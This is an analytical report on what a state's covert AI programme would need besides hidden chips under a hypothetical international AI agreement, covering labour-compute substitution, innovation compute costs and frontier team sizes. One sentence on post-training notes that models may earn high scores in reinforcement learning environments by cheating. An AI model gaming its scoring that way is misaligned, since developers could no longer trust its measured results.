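# What a secret AI programme needs besides chips: researchers, data, software and experience

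## What the analyst has to judge

A covert AI programme is AI development that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement it has signed. No agreement limiting AI development is in force today, but several research groups have drafted such agreements. Under these drafts, inspectors would look mainly for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models, and would probably miss some. An analyst who believes that a state has AI chips that the inspectors do not know about must judge what it could build with them. The chips set an upper limit, and how close the state gets to it depends on its researchers, training data, software and staff's experience with large training runs.

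### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developers begin with pre-training, in which they gather a very large body of text and code, clean it, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a training run takes six FLOP per active parameter per token.

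The average prediction error, called the loss, falls during pre-training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Besides chips, pre-training needs text, people who know which text to keep and in what proportions, and software that spreads one calculation over thousands of chips and recovers when some fail.

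Post-training turns the resulting predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A task with automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment. Someone has to build these environments and check that a model cannot earn a high score by cheating. Some developers save labour through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and therefore requires access to that model.

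Experiments come before both stages and continue alongside them. Researchers try a change to the network, the data or the training method on a small model, keep what helps, and try it again on a larger one. Research compute is the computation used for these experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. AI agents already do much of the routine work. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that by November 2026, agents at the companies wrote and ran code, repaired research infrastructure and carried out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Some researchers specialise in that judgement. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes an Anthropic team, called Science of Scaling, whose job is to reduce uncertainty about a large run before the company commits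 compute to it.

Evaluation means testing the model on problems whose answers the developers know or can check. It takes relatively few chips, but it requires good tests and people expert enough to write them. Without both, a developer can't tell whether a month of training improved the model.

### Why states might agree, and why inspectors look for chips

The usual argument for a limit is that developers might build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and call a risk of that size unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Others want a slowdown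 for more ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs and cyberattacks. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

A state that stops alone mostly falls behind. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that rivals can still cooperate against a shared danger, as the history of arms control shows, but that they may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other. Checking the computing that a state declares is a separate problem from making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

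The drafts differ considerably in what they forbid. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit certain research. They would also forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) outside a monitored facility. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, development continues slowly, all research is public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

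Both designs depend on finding the chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them, they are expensive and have few other uses, and only a handful of companies can make them. Ideas and datasets, by contrast, can cross a border on a memory stick. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because a secret site may be hard to detect and newer methods let several smaller sites train one model together.

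Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave some undetected. It is less clear what a covert project could do with those. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the AI Futures Project's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

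### Why a chip count is not enough

The first step, converting a number of chips into FLOP, is simple arithmetic, but the result also depends on how much of the chips' peak performance a training run can use. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a run turns 40% of that peak into useful work, a thousand H100s complete 10^24 FLOP, the proposed legal limit, in about 29 days. If poor software lowers the share to 20%, the same run takes 58 days.

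Going from FLOP to capability is much harder. Methods improve, and a model that developers train today is better than one they trained with the same computation a few years ago. This is algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues expect it to make models at their own legal limit more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. It is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. The stages of training also differ in what they return. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* makes the point that pre-training and the later training in reasoning convert computation into capability at different rates, so that two models with equal FLOP totals can differ widely in strength. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)

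Owning chips does not make an organisation a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. This is weaker evidence that know-how matters than it may seem, because most other owners of chips were never trying to build a frontier model.

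Hidden chips are worth more to a covert programme than their number suggests, because a company spends much of its computing on customers and a covert programme has none. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an AI company under no limits puts 66% of its compute into research and development of new capabilities. A covert programme that used all its compute for this would get as much research and development from its chips as such a company gets from about 50% more chips.

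### Three aims

A state might want any of three things from a covert programme, and these require very different inputs, so the question "Could these chips produce a dangerous model?" is too vague to answer.

The state might want to train a kind of model that others have already described in print. This needs competent engineers, a large body of text and working software, but little research compute, since others have already run the experiments that failed. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a thousand H100s would need roughly four months to train it. But there would be little point in rebuilding that particular model, because it is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Repeating published work is useful only where the state cannot get the finished model.

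A more ambitious state would try to keep pace with the best models that developers finished before the limits took hold, or the best that the agreement still lets them build. The makers of these models publish much less about how they built them. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks this know-how is worth guarding, though a company has commercial reasons to be cautious, and the redactions don't show how much time the hidden material would save a rival. A covert programme would have to possess the know-how already, steal it or work it out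 again.

Going beyond the permitted models requires new methods, and the evidence is mixed on how easily a hidden team could develop them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, who doubts that any detection method could find every cluster of that size. But Scher also reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A hidden team could therefore come up with ideas using few chips, but would need many more, and people able to choose what to test, to find out which ideas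 work. Barnett's sample covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show how much compute new post-training methods take to develop.

### Two kinds of state

Some states, most clearly the United States and China, already have laboratories that train models at or near the frontier. The two are unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. When such a state signs an agreement, it already has trained staff, tested software, cleaned datasets and perhaps the parameters of unreleased models. But the other parties know its laboratories and can guess which people a secret programme would need, so they may notice when a researcher leaves a famous laboratory for an unnamed institute.

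A state without such laboratories has to assemble a team mostly of people who have never done the work, and to start from published papers and open-weight models. It may attract less attention at first, but that advantage shrinks if it recruits abroad. The same thousand hidden chips are therefore less useful to it than to a state with such laboratories, and the difference should widen as the aim moves from following a known recipe to developing new methods.

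For either kind, the analyst should separate what the state held before the agreement from what it must renew in secret afterwards. The state already has its code, old datasets, downloaded models and the knowledge of its staff. It can easily copy the files, and inspections cannot remove what its engineers know. But it must keep obtaining fresh data, environments for new skills, replacements for staff who leave and methods invented after the agreement was signed. A programme aimed at a known recipe could rely largely on what the state already had, whereas one meant to go further will eventually need these new resources.

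How much new research a covert programme must do itself also depends on the agreement. If research stayed public, as in *AI 2040*, the programme could read every new result as it appeared. Under a research ban, new results would dwindle, and the programme would have to make most of its own discoveries. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

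### Bottlenecks, delays and slowdowns

The bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers and chips depend on each other. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and chips are of little use without good experiments to run on them. The paper uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a contributor to *AI 2040*, in which progress in methods is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is research compute.

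Under the formula, a hypothetical programme with a tenth of a leading laboratory's research labour and a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about 3.5% of the laboratory's rate (0.1^0.55 × 0.01^0.45). Doubling the labour would raise the programme's rate by 46%, and doubling the chips would raise it by 37%, so labour is the bottleneck for a modest increase. But matching the laboratory's labour would bring the programme to only 13% of the laboratory's rate, while matching its chips would bring it to 28%. Which input is the bottleneck therefore depends on how much more of each the state could obtain. It also depends on whether labour and compute replace each other as smoothly as the formula assumes, which is an empirical question.

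A shortage can also cause either a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown. Suppose that moving the training software to an unfamiliar chip delays a programme by six months, after which it works at full speed. Four years on, it is still six months behind where it would have been. A programme that works at half speed throughout is two years behind after four years, and falls another six months behind with each further year. An analyst who mistakes a delay for a slowdown will dismiss a programme that is about to recover, and the opposite mistake leads the analyst to expect a recovery that never comes.

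### The questions in order

For a given number of hidden chips, a given kind of state and a given aim, the analyst asks:

1. Do chips or people hold back AI research more, and how easily can one make up for a lack of the other?
2. How many researchers and engineers does the aim require?
3. How far can AI research assistants replace staff whom the state cannot find or trust?
4. Where would the training data come from, including the environments for post-training?
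5. If the hidden chips are domestic ones, such as Huawei's Ascend, how long does it take to move the training software to them, and how much speed is lost for good?
6. What is experience with large training runs worth, and how quickly can a new team acquire it?
7. What have Chinese laboratories under American export controls, and other developers short of compute, managed to build with the chips they had?
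8. Would watching researchers expose a programme whose chips the inspectors had missed?
9. When all these inputs come together in one notional programme, how much do they take away from what its chips alone would allow?

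## Testing whether chips or people are the bottleneck in research

Greenblatt's formula relies on an assumption about how easily research labour and research compute can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity determines whether a state that can't obtain more chips for a covert programme can make up for them by hiring more researchers. Most work on the question comes from the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid improvement in AI without any growth in the supply of chips. If extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little without extra experiments, the explosion would stall, and so would a hidden team with many people and few chips.

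### The production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from the records of frontier AI companies. Their model begins with the speed at which methods improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. θ (theta) is a constant for general productivity. φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is above 1, each proportional improvement is easier to find than the last, and if it is below 1, each is harder. F is research effort. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for people duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

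Research effort in turn depends on chips and people:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute and L is research labour. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is high, a team short of chips can compensate with more people, who design experiments more carefully and choose better ones. When σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines the effort, and any surplus of the other adds nothing. When σ is 1, the function simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ). Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ is 1, γ is 0.45 and λ is 1.

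### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies bought. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should raise its compute per researcher by σ%. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that people can replace chips fairly easily.

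Experiments probably have to grow with frontier models for their results to hold for those models. In a second version, they therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run, E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute). The factor x accounts for learning from small tests. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The theory doesn't permit a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people cannot replace experiments at all.

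The same history can support both conclusions because the result depends on which input matters for research. Over the period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and wages shrank as a share of the companies' spending. If raw computing is what matters, the companies shifted their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if research depends on experiments near frontier size, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. In that case, the companies spent more on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

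Whitfill and Wu distrust both estimates. The first uses better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the calculation should have barely changed it, and it fell sharply. Their headcounts mix researchers with operations and product staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Their data on research compute are the weakest. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

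An error in the ratio distorts the first estimate only if the ratio changed. The second estimate has more serious problems. Whitfill and Wu admit that it in effect assumes a constant number of frontier experiments. And since their figure for research compute is a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The calculation can therefore detect only whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. They did not, but this is weak evidence about experiments.

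The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that Epoch AI has suggested borrowing a number from elsewhere in the economy, such as American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Factories are not much like research laboratories, though, so this figure is mostly a placeholder.

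### What the elasticity does to a covert programme

Take a covert programme with 1% of an open rival's research compute and 10% of its research labour, and give the two inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5). The function then yields the following research effort, as a share of the rival's:

| Elasticity (σ) | As it stands | With ten times the researchers | With ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6% | 35% | 10% |
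| 1 | 3.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 10% |
| Near 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |

For the programme as it stands, the answers differ by less than a factor of five, so an analyst who needs only a rough figure for a small team can almost ignore the dispute. It matters once the state can recruit. If the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, people are clearly the bottleneck, and a state that matched its rival's research staff would reach about a third of the rival's effort with a hundredth of its chips, whereas if the elasticity is near zero, the new staff would add nothing.

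A programme's rate of progress need not be proportional to its research effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, a programme with 4.6% of its rival's effort progresses at 21% of the rival's rate, and one with 1% progresses at 10%. Whitfill and Wu do not estimate λ, so these figures are only illustrations, but any value below 1 favours the smaller programme. A value of φ below 1 does too, because a team that is further behind still has the easier improvements ahead of it.

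The pessimistic bottom row also assumes that the programme's experiments have to be as large as the rival's, but a programme that trains smaller models needs smaller experiments. The second version of the function uses research compute divided by training compute, so a programme whose models take 1% of the rival's training compute can run as many near-full-size experiments as the rival, even with 1% of the research compute. Its effort is then 10% of the rival's with σ near zero, and people are the bottleneck. An effort of 1% applies only to a state that wants to train models as large as its rival's. However, the programme with smaller models would be finding out what works for those models. It may also be worse than an experienced laboratory at predicting large runs from small ones, which would lower x and leave it with fewer useful experiments than expected from its chips alone.

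The result depends on the weights as well as the elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fix σ at 1 and give labour a weight of 0.8 and computing 0.2. With those weights the example programme reaches 6.3% of its rival's effort, or 40% if it matches the rival's research staff. They base the weights on a textbook result that in a competitive industry each input's weight equals its share of the industry's income, and they found that payroll is about 80% of the value added by American research and development organisations. Their formula fits several decades of AI papers, patents and benchmark scores reasonably well.

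But those organisations are mostly not AI companies, and few buy chips on a similar scale. The same reasoning gives labour a much lower weight for frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour weight of one third, the programme reaches 2.2% of its rival's effort, and only 4.6% if it matches the rival's staff. I therefore treat a labour weight of 0.8 as an upper limit.

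### How many chips past innovations took

A more direct approach is to look at what researchers used. For each of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the computation used for every model in the paper, and noted the hardware.

Some of the most important ideas were among those that needed the least computation. The experiments that produced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total and ran on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and engineers can check them without training a whole model. Testing them may still take a lot of hardware. The test of ZeRO, a technique for spreading the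 memory demands of training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a legal limit on computing. A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such limits are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

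The requirements are growing, however. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the amount of hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of eight chips would then be much less useful to an inventor than it would have been in 2018.

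It is hard to know how much of this growth reflects need. Researchers with plenty of chips tend to use them, and Barnett expects that under scarcity they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. More seriously, the catalogue covers only the experiments in the final papers and leaves out the failed ideas and early explorations that came before them. If nine ideas in ten fail, and each takes as much computation to test as the one that works, an innovation takes ten times the computation listed in the catalogue. The catalogue also leaves out much of the later work in which other teams checked that an idea still held for large models, and everything that companies have kept secret. Barnett's figures are thus a lower bound on the computation researchers used, though a team that used its chips sparingly might have managed with less.

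### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token after another), reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for methods that they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas earlier research had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and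 2023.

To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352-fold of this, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, for another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two make up 88% of the gain. If that is right, developers with large budgets have benefited much more from better methods than those with small budgets. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the largest model in the experiment, and the 88% depends on the curves staying straight over that whole range.

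*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which greatly help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. It classes the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, which runs only part of the network for each token, as compute-dependent. From published results, it estimates that the Transformer cut computation by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods it surveyed cut computation by a factor of about 1.7 at most.

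Sanderson and colleagues also ran small-scale tests, training language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and adding one method at a time. Two of the methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, reduce the computing resources used by attention, which a Transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones. They expected both to be compute-dependent. In the smaller model, the two methods were only 67% and 52% as efficient as the unmodified version, respectively, and in the larger one 93% and 96%. A combination of three compute-independent methods made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model and 1.8 times as efficient in the larger.

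Sanderson and colleagues regard this as confirmation of their scheme, but the evidence seems weak. Neither attention method beat the unmodified model at either size, so the tests show a disadvantage disappearing but not the promised benefit. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. A hidden team would have to worry that its own improvements that need little compute might shrink in the same way.

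The finding that the best ideas are most valuable at scale is compatible with Barnett's finding that many ideas took little computation to develop. The Transformer grew more valuable with scale, but its inventors could see on eight chips that it was good, because it outperformed the best earlier English-to-French translation system with less than a twentieth of the computation. But the scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced, published by Kaplan and others in 2020, recommended too little training data, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to experiments on models that were too small. A team limited to small experiments might well discover the next Transformer, but it might also adopt a wrong rule and be unable to detect the mistake.

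Two things limit the damage to a covert programme. First, both of these innovations are in the open literature, so the programme can use them without having to discover them. The handicap applies only to methods that other developers keep secret or have not yet found. Second, the models in these tests were small because of what academics can afford. The largest had about a ninth of a billion parameters. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take eight H100s roughly ten hours, or a thousand H100s five minutes. A programme with a thousand H100s can therefore test ideas on models far larger than those for which Gundlach and colleagues found such meagre gains, although still not on the largest models.

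### How fast methods improve

The faster methods improve, the more a fixed stock of hidden chips can do each year. For a long time the standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated faster progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They linked many benchmarks statistically to place models on one scale, even if the models had never taken the same test, and then separated the gains due to more training compute from those due to better methods. Epoch AI's shorter account of the work, published under the same title, gives the result as about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, about two and a half years of progress in methods would make up for a hundredfold shortage of training compute, compared with more than four years at the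 older rate.

Neither figure quite fits a programme whose stock of chips is fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show why. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to produce the second model, so the new methods appear to be about three times as efficient. But some of them may work well only in larger runs. If the company used the new methods with just 10^25 FLOP, it might match what the old methods do with 2.5 × 10^25, which would make the new methods only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

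Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Outsiders use estimates that span years, so the distortion could be larger in those. Cunningham and colleagues report figures from Gundlach's team that put pre-training progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If a programme will never have more chips than it has now, an analyst should lean towards the lower rates for whatever the programme must discover itself.

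Copying is much faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers only those models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He argues that their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks much more efficient by comparison. He expects the figure to fall to roughly the earlier estimates if those two models are excluded.

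Shah's objection is a good one if the aim is to measure how quickly the best methods improve. It matters less for a state that wants to reach a level that a wasteful developer has already reached. But followers in those years could read the leaders' papers and download open-weight models, and future followers may not have that help. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies might keep their innovations to themselves, and trailing developers would then improve considerably more slowly. A research ban would have a similar effect.

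The newest evidence comes from inside a frontier company, Anthropic, where Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models in particular, they have also underestimated recent progress in methods.

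On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, and considers it very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The worry is reasonable, because ten thousand hidden H100s running at 40% of their peak could complete 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

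Kaplan's figures show that better methods have reduced the compute a final training run needs to achieve a given result. But companies find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute, so the figures don't show that people matter more than chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments take nine times as much compute as final runs, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, a state that copied only the final run would be copying the part that used a tenth of the combined compute.

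Tadepalli makes a similar point about Anthropic's recent speed-up, 80% of which METR had attributed to AI systems doing research work. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute when its researchers become more productive, and that after allowing for this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

### What each side would have to show

Those who think that people can make up for missing chips need to know how much compute innovations take, including failed attempts. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute went into unpublished work. Proponents also need evidence that the methods that do best in experiments at a hundredth of full scale are usually the best at full scale. Finally, they need to show that methods still improve quickly when training compute stays fixed. Davidson proposes that a company could test this by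 training a model with its newest recipe at last year's scale.

Those who think chips are the bottleneck have to show that a well-staffed team slows down when it runs short of them. Their models often assume this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for instance, assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute investment in a way that rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The near-zero elasticity would be the obvious evidence for this dependence, but it is too close to circular to be strong evidence. A list of recent innovations, including some in post-training, that looked useless in small experiments and proved valuable in large ones would be better. The companies probably have such lists, but they have little reason to publish them.

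Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute directly. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and research compute and compare their progress. It could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

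The survey could rule out an elasticity (σ) near zero, but not much else. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.7, and no manager can estimate the effect that precisely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides up its compute, which would help to determine the weights but not the elasticity.

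A severe shortage would be far more informative. If a team keeps all its researchers but loses nine tenths of its research compute, its effort falls to 46% of the earlier level at an elasticity of 2.58, to 32% at 1, to 24% at 0.7 and to 10% when the elasticity is near zero. Companies are unlikely to do this to a good team on purpose, so the closest test is the record of laboratories that had capable researchers but could not buy the chips they wanted.

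## Counting the researchers and engineers required

Extra researchers can make up for missing chips only if the state can find them. Author lists from AI companies suggest that a few hundred people are enough to train a model near the frontier. Many of them do fairly common engineering work, but some have skills that very few people in the world have.

### The jobs in a frontier team

Pre-training researchers choose the design of the network, the mixture of data and the settings for the long training run. Post-training researchers plan the later training, including reinforcement learning. Data engineers collect and filter text and images. Systems engineers write the software that divides a run among thousands of chips, as well as kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic arithmetic on a chip. Cluster operators keep the chips, network and power supply working. Evaluators write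 and run the tests. In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs.

People can learn some of this work almost anywhere. A programmer can practise writing kernels on a single chip, cloud companies and supercomputing centres train cluster operators, and universities have plenty of people who could write hard test questions. People who have planned a large pre-training run, or written the software that keeps one running, are much harder to find, because they can practise these jobs only on clusters that few organisations own. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. This is one manager's guess, and it covers only the people who could lead such a project, a small part of the team.

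Post-training may be getting easier to staff. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that the model's post-training used no new algorithms. The company focused on producing more varied practice tasks with more reliable scoring, and credits these with essentially all of the improvement. Building such tasks is mostly software engineering, and far more people can do that than invent a training algorithm. DeepSeek is judging its own work, however, and a good new algorithm could change these staffing needs. The company also brought in more subject experts to define good pre-training data, so a covert programme would need some people from outside computing too.

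### How large the team has to be

Author lists are the best public evidence of team size. The table combines counts by Scher and colleagues with two more recent lists. One is from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the models that came before V4.1-Flash. The other is from *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model specialised in programming.

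| Model | People on the list |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 168 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 38 |

These lists include people a covert programme could do without. It would have little use for most of the 48 business and compliance staff, and 10 of DeepSeek's 270 researchers and engineers had already left when the report came out. Some of the technical work also serves customers. Much of the effort behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went into shrinking the working memory the model keeps for each conversation, which makes it cheaper to serve many users at once. A covert programme would want some of that saving, since models also generate a great deal of text during reinforcement learning, but it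 would have less reason to shrink the memory so far.

However, the lists omit outsiders whose work the team relied on. DeepSeek trained its model with an optimiser published by other researchers (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and used someone else's small open model to score the quality of images and text. A covert programme can use the same public tools, although its engineers would find it harder to ask the makers for help.

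Most author lists don't show who did the essential work. Yang and colleagues name 8 of their 38 authors as core contributors, but DeepSeek lists its authors alphabetically by first name. For DeepSeek, the nearest substitute is a 2025 study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Of the 223 people who appeared on any of the company's first five major papers, they found that only 31 appeared on all five and another 50 on four. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which covers seven papers. The total number of authors had grown to 356, but the number who appeared on every paper was still 31.

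The 31 people who appear on every paper are an indication of how many carry DeepSeek's experience from one model to the next. The count does not show that 31 people could have built the models, because appearing on every paper mostly shows that someone joined early and stayed. It would include a cluster operator who has been there from the start but leave out a brilliant researcher who arrived last year.

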